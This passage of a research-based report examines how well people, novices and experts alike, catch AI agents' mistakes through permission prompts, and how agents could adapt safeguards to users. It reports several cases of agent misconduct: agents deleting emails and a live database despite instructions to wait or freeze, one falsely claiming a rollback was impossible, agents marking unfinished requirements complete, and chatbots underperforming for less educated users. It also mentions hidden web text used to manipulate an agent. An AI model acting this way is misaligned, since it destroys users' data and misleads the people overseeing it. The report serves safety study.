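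For the third study, the researchers added the checklist to the full record and linked each item to the relevant evidence. Participants judged 77% of answers correctly with this design and 73% with the standard record. The paper's averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each design, and that the small improvement came only from no longer rejecting the occasional correct answer.

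Participants who correctly identified a wrong answer took less time with the new design, about 230 seconds on average compared with 271 with the standard record. But participants who accepted a wrong answer were more confident with the new design, at 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6. The researchers suspect that the green check marks beside completed requirements contributed to this, because the agent could mark a requirement as complete when it wasn't.

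Better records can reduce how much people have to read to check an agent's work. Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026), in *HANSEL*, examined 96 records of web agents at work and found that only about 25% of the steps were needed to check the answer. They built a tool that picks out the relevant pages and reopens them with the agent's searches and filters in place, so that a user can see, for example, that the agent searched the wrong city. In a study with 14 participants, the tool reduced time and effort on tasks that people completed correctly, but that doesn't necessarily mean it helps people miss fewer errors.

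Neither study compares novices with experts. A list of assumptions might help experts more, because they can recognize which assumption is wrong. Or it might help novices more, because it can draw their attention to a choice they would not have thought to question. For example, someone who visits the aquarium regularly would know that an estimated ticket price was wrong, while a first-time visitor would at least learn that the agent had guessed.

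### Domain expertise or time on the tool?

To verify an agent's result, a person needs some independent idea of what a correct result would look like. Domain expertise provides this. A data scientist knows that a model shouldn't predict a label from the variables that define it, and the photographer knows which pictures belong in the archive.

Using an agent teaches people different things, such as how to recognize when it has stalled, where to find its records and which instructions it tends to misunderstand. This knowledge helps them supervise the agent and recover from obvious failures, and it can help them decide where to look for mistakes. But a designer could use an agent every day for years without learning why a circular label is a problem.

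Long use may even lead people to check less. One person whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed checked an AI system's work at first but later stopped: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Stopping can be reasonable when an agent is reliable and the stakes are low, because checking everything then wastes time. But after seeing an agent do well on familiar tasks, someone may also trust it on a task where it does worse.

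The evidence mostly fits this account. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, experience with agent tools was not clearly associated with whether people resolved the defects. In the study of tampered agents, frequent AI users were no better at noticing problems. But Claude Code sessions with more expert users succeeded more often, although the expertise ratings partly reflected requests for verification.

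But the evidence is limited. An experiment with 36 people could easily miss a moderate benefit from experience with agents, and using AI often is not the same as spending a long time with one agent. None of these studies measured both people's domain expertise and how long they had used the tool, and then compared how well they found the same errors.

Domain expertise also doesn't ensure that people check an agent's work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research showing that experienced developers take shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests or that an agent will follow its plan. These shortcuts often work, but they don't catch problems like the silent defects.

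The best direct evidence that domain expertise helps people catch an AI system's mistakes comes from the mammography experiment, in which very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions about twice as often as less experienced ones. The radiologists judged one image at a time, whereas someone checking an agent's work may have to find one bad assumption among dozens of steps. Researchers don't yet know how much of the experts' advantage carries over to that task.

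## Surveys, interviews and reported incidents

Claude Code users approve nearly all permission prompts, but usage logs don't show how many they read. Researchers can ask users about this in surveys and interviews, and the answers also give reasons for behavior that logs only record. However, almost everyone who has answered so far works in software or studies it, and people don't always describe their own habits accurately.

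### How developers say they answer prompts

Salerno and colleagues surveyed 115 practitioners, 107 of whom answered questions about permission prompts. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read prompts carefully, 33.6% skim them, and 20.6% approve them by default. These groups overlap because respondents could choose more than one answer.

Many respondents look at only part of a prompt. About 32% check which file it names, and 25% focus on the command or title. Someone who read only the title of the photographer's prompt would see "Remove empty folder" and miss the name `photos`.

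About 62% of respondents said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, 59% would never give it access to email or other personal information, and 56% would never give it administrator rights. Only 23% would never let an agent delete anything, though 69% were less willing to allow deletion than other actions.

A limit like this protects people only if they notice when a prompt exceeds it. Someone who approves prompts by default could grant administrator rights without realizing it. In Wu and colleagues' survey of 203 developers, 21% said they often let an agent read secrets or other sensitive files without close review.

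In the first survey, 33.6% of respondents said they had become less careful about prompts over time. This is the closest the survey comes to measuring an effect of experience, but Salerno and colleagues don't report how many had become more careful. One practitioner they interviewed worried about permissions at first, but the requests were so similar that "after that, I stopped caring". Another became more cautious after reading "horror stories" about agents.

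Deadlines can also lead people to check less. One interviewee said they had three hours to deliver something, so they decided to test the agent's work and ship it without reading any of it. Someone like this may already know how to review carefully, so more training would probably not help much.

### Looking for differences by experience

Neither survey breaks down its results by experience. Salerno and colleagues asked respondents how long they had worked in IT and how long they had used AI assistants, but did not report results by either measure. About 30% had worked in IT for five years or less. That group is so small that the share who had become less careful would have to differ from the share among more experienced respondents by more than 25 percentage points for the survey to detect the difference reliably. Only about 5% of respondents were newcomers who had used AI assistants for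 less than six months.

The paper lists each interviewee's seniority. Two of the people who described the least careful use of agents were senior practitioners. One was the person with the three-hour deadline. The other complained of having to click something every 10 seconds, sometimes turned prompts off altogether, and described crossing their fingers and hoping for the best. A junior interviewee skimmed prompts, but stepped in when the agent claimed to have made a change without showing it, and asked a second agent to assess the first one's conclusions. These examples show that senior practitioners aren't always careful, but with only three juniors among the 18 interviewees, they don't show which group is more careful.

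Wu and colleagues also asked about programming experience but don't compare their results by it. Their respondents had used agents for a median of 12 months, and half used them daily. When the researchers studied people who knew of security incidents, they accounted for how long and how often respondents had used agents, but they don't report whether either was associated with less careful approval.

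One of their results does suggest that individual differences matter. Respondents rated how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 kinds of work, such as testing and planning. Differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variation in these ratings, and differences between kinds of work for only 2.1%. Experience could be part of the reason, but so could temperament or an employer's rules. The paper cites a separate survey of 448 Microsoft developers, in which those with more AI experience were willing to accept more autonomy. This agrees with the Claude Code logs, where long-time users chose full auto-approve more often.

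Developers in the survey who granted more autonomy did not report using more safeguards in any of the 110 comparisons the researchers made. The survey therefore gives no sign that long-time users make up for this freedom with other protections, such as a sandbox.

The survey's main result is that 61% of careful code reviewers often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. This may be less worrying than it sounds, because doing so for a single type was enough to be counted. Among all respondents, the share for any single type ranged from 21% for reading secrets to 36% for using the internet or connected services. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that approving a familiar, low-risk action without a close look can be reasonable.

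Developers who inspected diffs (line-by-line lists of changes to files) said they were more careful about four of the seven types, including destructive commands. A software background might help in this way, since people who can't read code get little use from a diff of it. But naturally careful people may both inspect diffs and read prompts, in which case inspecting diffs would not itself make them more careful.

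The surveys also seem to disagree about how people respond to high stakes. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 70.1% of practitioners said they oversee an agent more closely when the work is important or risky. But in the other survey, developers who worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported approving actions without close review more than other developers did, for six of the seven types of action. These results could both be right, because a developer may be more careful with a hospital system than with a hobby project and still be less careful than a colleague who only builds websites.

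### What newcomers regretted delegating

*Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) studied people at the start of their experience with agents, using 20 computer science undergraduates. All had used ChatGPT. Twelve had used tools that act on a user's behalf, usually only a few times, and none had used OpenClaw, the agent in the study.

Each student gave OpenClaw five everyday tasks, using invented documents and a test email account. After each task, they rated the agent from 1 to 5 on several questions. The table shows the averages.

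| Task | Stakes | How well the agent did | Trust in the agent | Wanted it to ask before acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline in a folder | Low | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | Moderate | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | Moderate | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | Low | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | High | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

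The students' caution depended on more than the stakes. Submitting the wrong file could have hurt their grades, yet they trusted the agent to check which file to submit about as much as they trusted it to plan a schedule. The email stood out because it went to another person and nobody could recall it. In the submission check, the agent only identified the right file, so a student could look at it before handing anything in.

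When asked about the riskiest or most confusing part of the task, all 20 students mentioned that OpenClaw sent the email without showing it to them first. Eighteen wanted a preview. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction "delegation regret", meaning that users regret what the agent did without their approval even if it did the job well. Eight students had a milder version in the scheduling task, where they were surprised that the agent had saved a file in their folder.

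The task was to write and send the email, so sending it was not overreach in the strict sense. One student acknowledged having told the agent to send the email, but still thought it should have paused for a person to review the text first. These users, then, do not always mean a request as permission to take the last step without review.

The ratings don't prove that irreversibility caused the drop in trust. The agent also did worst on the email, so some students may have trusted it less because of the writing. Every student did the tasks in the same order, so the email was also the first time they saw this agent contact someone. But trust returned to 3.95 in the next task, so the students don't seem to have lost confidence in the agent as a whole.

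Pochampally and colleagues expect less technical people to be at least as cautious. That seems plausible for email, since people know that a sent message is hard to take back. It is less plausible for shell commands, because a user must understand a command to know that it is irreversible. The photographer might want as much control as these students but not know to use it on `rm -rf photos`.

People who want an agent to ask before acting may still approve requests they should refuse. In Yan's experiment, participants usually chose to have the agent ask first, then approved most of the overreach it asked about. The students never had the chance to refuse the email, so their study doesn't measure how often they would have stopped it. Still, their answers suggest that newcomers don't generally want to hand over everything. The 20 students were chosen from a wider survey of 64, in which only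 6% preferred full delegation.

### Three agents that deleted data

Incidents can show the whole course of a loss, including parts that surveys and experiments leave out, such as whether the user could recover the data. Three well-known cases involve people with very different backgrounds.

Summer Yue directs alignment research at Meta's Superintelligence Labs, working to make AI systems behave as people intend. In February 2026, OpenClaw deleted more than 200 emails from her main inbox, according to TechBriefly (2026). Jason Lemkin, a technology entrepreneur, was testing an agent from the coding company Replit in July 2025 when it deleted a live database (Fortune, 2025). Google's Antigravity erased a Greek photographer's drive. The Register's *Google Antigravity vibe-codes user's entire drive out of existence* (2025) calls him Tassos M and describes him as knowing only a little web coding.

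| | Yue | Lemkin | Tassos M |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent could reach | Her main inbox | A company's live database | A whole drive |
| What was meant to stop it | An instruction to wait for her approval | An instruction to make no changes | Nothing, since he used full auto-approve |
| What it deleted | More than 200 emails | Records of over 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies | Everything on the drive |
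| Could the user undo it? | Unclear | Yes | No, but he had copies of most files |

Yue had told the agent to suggest what it would archive or delete, and not to act until she said so. She had tested it for weeks on a small, unimportant inbox, where it performed well. According to Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok*, she believes the much larger inbox triggered compaction, in which an agent's software shortens a long history so that the model can keep working. If so, the software may have dropped her instruction.

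Yue's attempts to interrupt the agent also failed. Krebs on Security (2026) describes screenshots in which she ordered it to stop by instant message while it kept deleting emails. In the end, she ran to the computer the agent was on. Ahmed (2026) reports in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* that Yue called the episode a "rookie mistake", but doesn't say whether she got the emails back.

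Yue is an expert on how AI systems can go wrong, and she took two precautions that many users would skip. But her instruction did not remove the agent's ability to delete emails, and her test inbox was too small to show what would happen in the real one. The good test results also gave her a reason to trust the agent more.

Lemkin also relied on an instruction. He had declared a "code and action freeze", but the agent could still change the live database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that this "should never be possible" and announced that the company would automatically separate development and live databases. He also promised a planning-only mode, which suggests that only the instruction had enforced the freeze.

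The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier state, would not work, and he seems to have believed it at first. But The Stack points out that Replit's introductory documentation described a rollback feature that covered database changes. Lemkin eventually recovered the data.

He later told Fortune that if he had understood AI systems better, "the same things would have happened", but he would have challenged the agent's claim that the data was gone. This is one person's opinion in hindsight, but it fits the evidence that people who use an agent for longer learn to deal with its failures.

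Tassos best fits the suspicion about inexperienced users. He had the least software experience of the three and gave his agent the most freedom, using Turbo mode, a setting that let it run commands without asking him. According to the agent's message afterward, a command meant to clear a project's temporary files had targeted the whole drive. The deletion bypassed the Recycle Bin. Tassos accepted part of the blame but argued that Google should have protected users against such an obviously dangerous command.

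A permission prompt might not have saved his files, because he would have had to notice that the command named the wrong location, in a project he needed an agent to program. Limiting which folders the agent could reach would have worked even if he missed the error. Copies on a second drive saved most of his work, and keeping them required no programming knowledge.

Other cases involve both software developers and people in other fields, so they don't settle whether inexperienced people are at greater risk. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that in November 2026 Claude deleted a year of lecture notes belonging to the law professor William Baude, who recovered them through the file-storage service Dropbox. Baude was an expert in the documents, though perhaps not in software. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted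 in 103 seconds* reports that a developer lost the files to Claude Code.

### Why there is no rate by experience

To compare how often experienced and inexperienced users let an agent do harm, researchers would need to count the harmful actions in each group and measure how much each group uses agents. A list of incidents includes only some of the harmful actions and does not show how much either group uses agents.

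Suppose that in one month newcomers run 100,000 agent sessions and lose important files in 10, while developers run 1,000,000 and lose important files in 50. Newcomers lose files twice as often per session. But a complete list of the losses would contain five times as many from developers as from newcomers, so a reader could easily conclude that developers were more careless.

Existing lists of incidents are also far from complete. Yue's post had close to 10 million views by early March 2026, and people discussed it on the main stage of a large technology conference in Barcelona. Much of that interest came from her job, because losing control of an agent is more newsworthy when it happens to an AI safety researcher than to a bookkeeper. A dramatic deletion is also more likely to become news than a wrong figure in a budget, which the user may never discover. If inexperienced users notice fewer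 errors, they will also report fewer.

News reports don't reliably record experience, either. Fortune introduces Lemkin's test as a software engineer's experiment, then describes him as a tech entrepreneur. Tassos told The Register that he was not a developer, but a Google spokesperson answering its questions called him "this developer". Anyone sorting incidents by the user's background could therefore put two of these three people in the wrong group. Even basic facts can differ between reports. California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* states that Lemkin could not roll back the changes.

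Surveys avoid some of these problems, because researchers know how many people answered and can ask everyone how experienced they are. Wu and colleagues could have compared how often beginners and experienced users admit to approving actions without close review, but that wouldn't have measured how many harmful actions each group let through.

The answers also depend on how the question is asked. Among the practitioners Salerno and colleagues surveyed, 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions, but only 47.7% said they read prompts carefully. In addition, 73% of survey respondents said they fully understood what their agents did, while almost half of the interviewees, who had to answer in their own words, described partial understanding or none. The survey respondents and interviewees were different people, but a multiple-choice question probably makes it easier to claim full understanding.

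Surveys may distort comparisons between novices and experts, because people with different levels of experience may misjudge their own care in different directions. The groups could still be compared if everyone exaggerated to the same degree. In the data-science study, however, novices tended to overestimate their involvement and experts to underestimate it, so a survey of those people would have made the novices look more careful relative to the experts than they were.

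Surveys of current users also miss people who have stopped using agents. Tassos, for example, said he didn't expect to use Antigravity again. If many inexperienced users quit after a bad loss, those left to survey will be the lucky or careful ones, and beginners will look safer than they are.

People who use agents without a major loss rarely make the news. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) describes a woman with no formal training in software engineering who used a coding agent as the main developer of a working healthcare platform. She could not realistically review all of the code, so she had to rely on other controls. A list of incidents would include her only if something went badly wrong, but an incident rate for inexperienced users would have to count her sessions too.

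## Should an agent be more careful with inexperienced users?

Nobody has measured whether inexperienced users let agents do more harm, but the people who design agents still have to decide how to treat them. Being more careful with a newcomer could mean three different things:

- Asking more often: the agent shows more permission prompts. The photographer would have to approve moving and renaming files as well as deleting them.
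- Doing less: the agent skips a risky step or replaces it with a safer one, without needing to ask. It might move the `photos` folder to the Trash or leave it where it is.
- Explaining more: the agent asks as often as before, but each prompt gives more help. It might warn that the folder holds 12,000 pictures and that the computer has no other copy of them.

A user can gain a lot from one of these and almost nothing from another.

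### When a prompt is worth its cost

A permission prompt prevents harm only if the action is harmful and the user refuses it. The value of a prompt is therefore roughly:

p × k × L − t

Here, p is the chance that the action is harmful, k is the user's catch rate, L is the loss if a harmful action goes ahead, and t is the loss from asking.

Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of one kind of action is harmful, that each harmful action costs the user $1,000, and that answering a prompt takes $1 worth of time and attention. The table uses three catch rates based on the experiments: about 5% for Anthropic's testers late in a session, 13.6% for all of those testers, and about 60% for Yan's participants. The table shows how much the catch rate matters, but it doesn't compare novices with experts.

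| Catch rate | Value of a prompt | Value after counting wrong refusals | The same, if the loss is $3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −$0.50 | −$1.67 | −$0.67 |
| 13.6% | $0.36 | −$0.81 | $1.91 |
| 60% | $5.00 | $3.83 | $15.83 |

In the simplest version, a prompt is worthwhile only if the user catches more than 10% of harmful actions. For someone who catches 5%, each prompt costs $1 and avoids an expected loss of 50 cents, so asking more often makes things slightly worse.

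Users also refuse some harmless actions. Suppose they refuse 5.9% of them, as Yan's participants did, and lose $20 worth of useful work each time. That adds about $1.17 to the average cost of a prompt, so the user now has to catch about 22% of harmful actions for the prompt to be worthwhile.

An inexperienced user may have more to lose, for example because they have never set up a backup. If the possible loss is $3,000 instead of $1,000, a prompt becomes worthwhile even at a catch rate of 13.6%. But the prompt still protects the user badly, as the next table shows. The table compares four things an agent could do in this case, counting the expected loss, the user's time and any useful work that doesn't get done.

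| What the agent does | Average cost if the user catches 13.6% | Average cost if the user catches 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Acts without asking | $30.00 | $30.00 |
| Asks first | $28.09 | $14.17 |
| Never takes this kind of action | $19.80 | $19.80 |
| Acts without asking, but an undo feature limits the loss to $150 | $1.50 | $1.50 |

Without an undo feature, the agent should prompt the better reviewer, while the other user would be better off if it never took this kind of action. With undo, both users do far better, and their catch rates no longer matter. Adding a prompt as well would leave even the user who catches 60% worse off.

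The undo figures leave out the cost of storing copies, and some actions, such as sending an email or paying a stranger, can't be undone. An agent can still do less in those cases, for example by saving the email as a draft or staying under a spending limit.

Longer explanations help by raising the catch rate. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the most detailed screen raised it from 45.0% to 75.8%. If a harmful action would lose the user $1,000 and the chance of harm were 1%, an improvement of that size would prevent another $3.08 of expected loss per prompt. The longer explanation might cost $1 in extra reading time and about $1.17 in additional wrong refusals, so it would be worth giving. If only one action in 1,000 were harmful, it would prevent about 31 cents of expected loss per prompt, which is less than the cost of the reading time alone. Long explanations therefore make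 sense for risky actions but not for routine ones, even when the user is a beginner.

The model uses a fixed catch rate, but asking more often may lower it. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions, one of them harmful. If it asks about all 100 and the user catches 5% of harmful actions, the chance of stopping the harmful one is 5%. If it asks only about the ten that look riskiest, those ten include the harmful action 60% of the time, and the user, less tired by prompts, catches 17%, then the chance is about 10%, twice as high with a tenth of the prompts.

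### Asking about what the user knows

An agent can also ask a question that the user knows enough to answer. The photographer can't judge the command `rm -rf photos`, but can easily answer "Are the pictures in this folder your only copies?"

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, distinguishes an agent's agency, which depends on what its tools let it do, from its autonomy, which is how far its designers intend it to work without the user. An agent that runs all day in the background but can only use a calculator has low agency and high autonomy. In these terms, making an agent ask the user more often reduces its autonomy, while preventing it from deleting files reduces its agency.

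The essay treats autonomy as a choice that designers make, rather than something that follows from how capable the agent is. It defines five levels by the role the user plays, from least to most autonomous:

1. Operator: the user plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on request.
2. Collaborator: the user and the agent both plan and carry out tasks, and the user can take over the agent's work at any time.
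3. Consultant: the agent plans and does the work, but turns to the user for knowledge, preferences and direction. The user may have no way to take over directly.
4. Approver: the user mainly accepts or refuses what the agent proposes.
5. Observer: the user watches the agent work.

The least autonomous agent may not suit beginners, because it puts the user in the operator role, which demands the most of them. The essay recommends this role for work that combines high stakes with high expertise. A photographer who can't use the command line, for example, would struggle to direct an agent that works there.

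Collaboration depends more on how long someone has used the tool. People divide work with an agent more efficiently if they know its strengths and weaknesses. According to the essay, learning to delegate well may take time. A newcomer may delegate tasks they should do themselves and keep tasks the agent should do.

Consulting suits the photographer better because it uses their domain expertise. It works only if the agent asks about the right things, so the essay argues that the agent should know what expertise and preferences the user can contribute, and suggests that it may need a training period with each user. The agent could then consult the photographer about which pictures to keep, without needing them to approve shell commands.

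### Estimating a user's experience

The simplest way for an agent to learn what a user can contribute is to rely on what they say about themselves, but a user who is tired of prompts has a reason to claim to be an engineer. Someone else could also plant a false claim in hidden text on a web page, to make the agent think it is working for a system administrator who doesn't want warnings.

Even an accurate job title can mislead an agent about a user's skill, because expertise varies by task. A senior engineer who is new to Rust may still need no help with `rm`.

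Mistaking a beginner for an engineer is the worse error, because the beginner may lose files, while an engineer treated as a beginner just reads a few unnecessary explanations. An agent can therefore believe a user who says they are new, but should require better evidence before it drops a safeguard because someone says they are an expert.

Time on the tool is harder to fake, because software can count a user's sessions accurately. But a high count doesn't show what the user has learned. The bookkeeper, for example, uses an agent daily but can't read its commands. Long use can also make people less attentive. A third of the practitioners Salerno and colleagues surveyed said this had happened to them. An experienced user might therefore need shorter explanations but just as much protection against approving something by reflex.

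An agent can learn more about the task at hand from the wording of a request. A photographer who asks it to "keep the XMP sidecars" (small files that store edits to a picture) clearly knows about photo archives, but the agent can't tell from this whether they know the shell. Someone who pastes in `rsync -a --delete` from a forum may look like an engineer without knowing what `--delete` does. An expert writing in a second language, or in a hurry, may look like a beginner.

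Careful and careless users can leave the same record of approvals, so past approvals may not show what a user will accept, even though they seem like the most direct evidence of it. If a user approved actions out of fatigue, an agent that learns from the record would treat those approvals as lasting permission.

### Predicting a person's permission choices

In their study of data sharing with an imagined assistant, Wu, Yang and colleagues also tested how well software could make permission decisions for people. Using valid responses from 203 participants, they tried to predict some of each person's answers from the rest.

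Their system combined a language model with a method, common in recommendation systems, that finds participants who made similar choices. The model, OpenAI's o3-mini, received the participant's earlier decisions, age range, education, gender, use of AI and attitudes to privacy. The researchers tested the system on 7,563 decisions by 181 people.

| Earlier decisions available to the system | Accuracy | Refusals wrongly predicted as permission |
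|---|---|---|
| None | 66.9% | 30.6% |
| Decisions on 1–4 requests | 77.7% | 25.4% |
| Decisions on 4–16 requests | 85.1% | 15.2% |

Even a short history helped a lot. When the system made only its most confident predictions, its accuracy rose to 94.4%, but those predictions covered just 25.9% of the decisions. A product built this way would still have to ask the user about the other three-quarters.

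Accuracy can be as misleading here as an approval rate. About 69% of the decisions in the test were permissions, so a system that always predicted "yes" would have been right about 69% of the time, slightly more often than the version with no history. But the always-yes system would have predicted none of the refusals, while the version with no history correctly predicted about 69% of them.

The system was weakest for people with no record of past decisions, such as new users, who would need it most. Without that record, it was twice as likely to predict permission where the person would have refused. Its accuracy also varied widely between people. It predicted every decision correctly for 12.7% of participants but averaged 69.7% accuracy for the least predictable fifth. For one person, who shared freely in some areas of life and refused in others, it was right 49% of the time.

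The test also left out some of the hardest cases, those in which participants had asked the assistant to check with them again next time. These made up more than half of all answers. The test included only "always share" and "never share", so the results don't show whether software can recognize when a person wants to decide case by case.

A bigger problem is that correctly predicting what a user would allow doesn't necessarily lead to a good decision. All but 3.0% of participants agreed at least once to share data that the task didn't need, and a system that predicted their choices perfectly would share it too. This might be a real preference for users who understand the requests, but the system would also repeat the choices of users who misunderstand them.

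A user's past choices may also stop reflecting what they want after they see an agent make a mistake. In the same study, the share of participants who never chose "always share" rose from 17.2% to 25.6% when the assistant mistakenly asked for unnecessary data.

The study covered only data sharing in imagined situations. The same accuracy may not hold for deleting files or spending money, where users have less chance to build up a useful record, since few people will approve 16 permanent deletions of photo archives before they make a bad decision.

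### What OpenAI and Anthropic want their models to do

AI developers have to take some position on these questions because they train their models how to treat users. OpenAI states its position in the Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a version built on five values: staying faithful to people's intentions, minimizing harm, being honest and transparent, supporting human agency, and acting with care.

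Two of these values apply directly to inexperienced users. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, and care includes paying attention to the circumstances of the people affected. An agent that explains a deletion to the photographer does both, while one that silently refuses to delete anything for photographers might show care but wouldn't help them understand or choose.

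OpenAI discusses this tension in a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026). It argues that a model that follows instructions only literally is least useful in situations its users didn't foresee, but that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants undermines that person's agency by "substituting its own judgment, risking paternalism or worse". OpenAI says the model should point out consequences the user may have overlooked and help them reflect, without treating its guess about their eventual decision as one they have already made. It gives the example of someone who might later regret sending an angry email.

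For the photo archive, this fairly clearly means the agent should warn the photographer that the folder contains the only copies. If the photographer understands this and still wants to delete them, the agent shouldn't refuse on the grounds that photographers usually regret it.

Since the update, users can also explicitly override part of the protection, the principle "Control and communicate side effects." Mowshowitz regrets the change, although he also reports an assessment by one of Anthropic's Opus models that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already do. The override is useful to an engineer working on disposable files, but a beginner might use it just to stop the interruptions, without knowing which side effects they had agreed to.

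The Spec also limits what a model should infer about people from past conversations and other context. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) describes several rules that would apply to estimates of experience:

- The model should distinguish what a user said from what it inferred.
- It shouldn't treat a one-off request as a lasting preference unless the user says so.
- Inferred preferences must never override explicit instructions of equal or higher authority.
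- When something is unclear, sensitive or costly, the model should state its assumption or ask.

One example in the Spec is an agent that pays invoices automatically but asks first if a supplier's bank details have changed. The agent doesn't need to know how experienced the user is. Changed bank details are a common sign of fraud, and a payment to the wrong account is hard to recover, so an experienced accountant would want the prompt as much as a beginner would.

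These are aims, which current models may not meet. KIberblick quotes OpenAI as acknowledging that models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

Anthropic's constitution for Claude describes the character and values the company wants its models to have. The version published in January 2026 reaches conclusions similar to the Spec's about inexperienced users, though Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with the Spec's emphasis on principles and rules of action. Claude should treat a user as a relatively trusted adult member of the public unless there are signs otherwise. It should adjust if it has good reason to think it is talking to a child, but shouldn't make assumptions about someone's age from inconclusive evidence.

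Under the constitution, Claude should also be more cautious about instructions that unlock riskier behavior than about instructions to be more conservative. This is a reason to believe "I'm new to this" more readily than "I'm an expert, skip the warnings". According to the constitution, people also differ in the explanations they want. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, and relying on Claude is fine if the person would endorse it on reflection.

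Anthropic's constitution bases an agent's caution largely on the action it is about to take. Because stopping to wait for a person can waste a lot of time, the constitution encourages Claude to look for ways to keep working, such as making its choices reversible. But it calls for special caution before destructive actions, because that is usually when a pause is most likely to be worth the time. The p × k × L − t model makes the same comparison but also includes the user's ability to answer well.

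### Adapting to the person or to the action

There is a good case for adapting to the user. An engineer and a photographer can face the same command with very different chances of understanding it and very different losses if it goes wrong. The same prompt may protect the engineer but not the photographer, so treating them identically isn't necessarily fair. An agent that does so will also explain too much to the engineer or too little to the photographer.

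One argument for adapting only to the action is that an agent can reliably check facts about it without guessing about the user. It can check whether a folder is empty, whether another copy exists, whether an email is going outside the company and whether a payment can be reversed. The stakes also vary far more than catch rates do. In the illustrative model, the highest catch rate is 12 times the lowest, while the loss from a deletion can range from nothing, for an empty folder, to a decade of photos. Misjudging the action will therefore often lead to worse decisions than knowing nothing about the user.

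Some apparent effects of inexperience come from the user's situation. If inexperienced users lose more data because they have no backup, for example, the agent can check for a backup instead of estimating their experience. This would also protect an experienced engineer who forgot to make one.

The best way to describe an action can also depend on the user. "This permanently deletes 12,000 pictures" is clear to almost anyone, but an explanation of a database change may need to differ for an accountant and an engineer. Adapting the explanation is also less risky than adapting the safeguards, because if the agent guesses wrong, the user can ask for a simpler or more technical version, provided that the short version still states the main consequence.

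Four objections to adapting to the person deserve separate answers, because they apply to different kinds of adaptation.

One objection is that being more careful with inexperienced users is paternalistic, because an adult who wants to delete their own files shouldn't need to pass a test first. This objection is strong when an agent does less for beginners and won't let them change that. It is much weaker against explanations and undo, which don't take away any options. A bare prompt also does little for a person's freedom if they can't understand it, as when the photographer approves "Remove empty folder" without meaning to delete the pictures.

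An agent that thinks a user is uneducated might do worse work for them, and there is some evidence that chatbots do this. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 on multiple-choice questions paired with short descriptions of invented users. The models tended to answer less accurately when the description suggested less education or weaker English. Claude 3 Opus refused about 11% of questions from less educated users who were not native English speakers, compared with 3.6% when there was no description.

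Those models are far out of date, and they answered questions rather than taking actions, so the figures may not apply to today's agents. But the experiment shows that a model can change the quality of its answers when it only needed to change their style. A developer that adapts an agent to users' experience should give it identical tasks with different user descriptions and check that it completes them equally well. If beginners get more warnings but also more unfinished work, some will reasonably claim to be experts to get better results.

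**Privacy.** Estimating experience can mean collecting information that the task doesn't need. Wu, Yang and colleagues built a system that used education, age and gender, and a user might not want an agent to set their permissions on that basis. Even an otherwise harmless estimate could cause trouble if an agent shared it with the wrong person, for example by mentioning in a report to a manager that an employee seemed not to understand the database.

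OpenAI's Spec addresses part of this. According to KIberblick, a model shouldn't use context merely because it is available, and should consider whether information that suits a private answer also belongs in an email or a shared document. It should also fully and correctly answer questions about how it used context. A user who asks "Why are you explaining this to me?" should therefore get a true answer, and could then correct a wrong estimate of their experience. An agent could avoid much of the problem by using only what the user has said about the current task and forgetting it afterward.

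An estimate of which users catch few harmful actions also identifies the users who are easiest to exploit. A company could show its most expensive option to people who approve everything, or an agent trying to finish a task could delay asking for approval until the user is tired. In a March 2026 explanation of its Model Spec, OpenAI points to its commitment to optimize responses for users' benefit, and not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit them. That commitment prohibits steering users to expensive options for profit, but users can't easily check whether it is kept.

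Technical design can help with the second problem. Wu, Yang and colleagues envision running their permission system in the software around the agent, where the agent's language model can't access it directly. If the agent can't see the estimate of a user's expertise, it can't use that estimate to choose when to ask for permission. This separation would also stop hidden text in a web page from raising a user's rating by persuading the agent that the user is an expert.

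Designers can also limit the damage from all of these problems by using estimates of experience only to add safeguards. Every user would start with safeguards based on what the action could destroy and whether anyone can reverse it. If a user seemed inexperienced, the agent could add an explanation or an extra way to recover. It would remove safeguards only if the user asked, however expert they seemed. Experienced users would have to spend some time turning off safeguards they don't need. Beginners could turn safeguards off too, so this approach wouldn't fully protect them.

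## Default settings that protect inexperienced users

Choosing a safe setting can take as much knowledge as judging whether a command is safe. In Claude Cowork, users can label each tool in a connected app, such as the tool that sends email. According to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork*, a tool labeled "Needs approval" triggers a permission prompt in Manual mode. In Auto mode, the same tool runs without asking unless an automated check flags the action. A user who wants to approve every email in that mode has to choose a different label, "Always ask".

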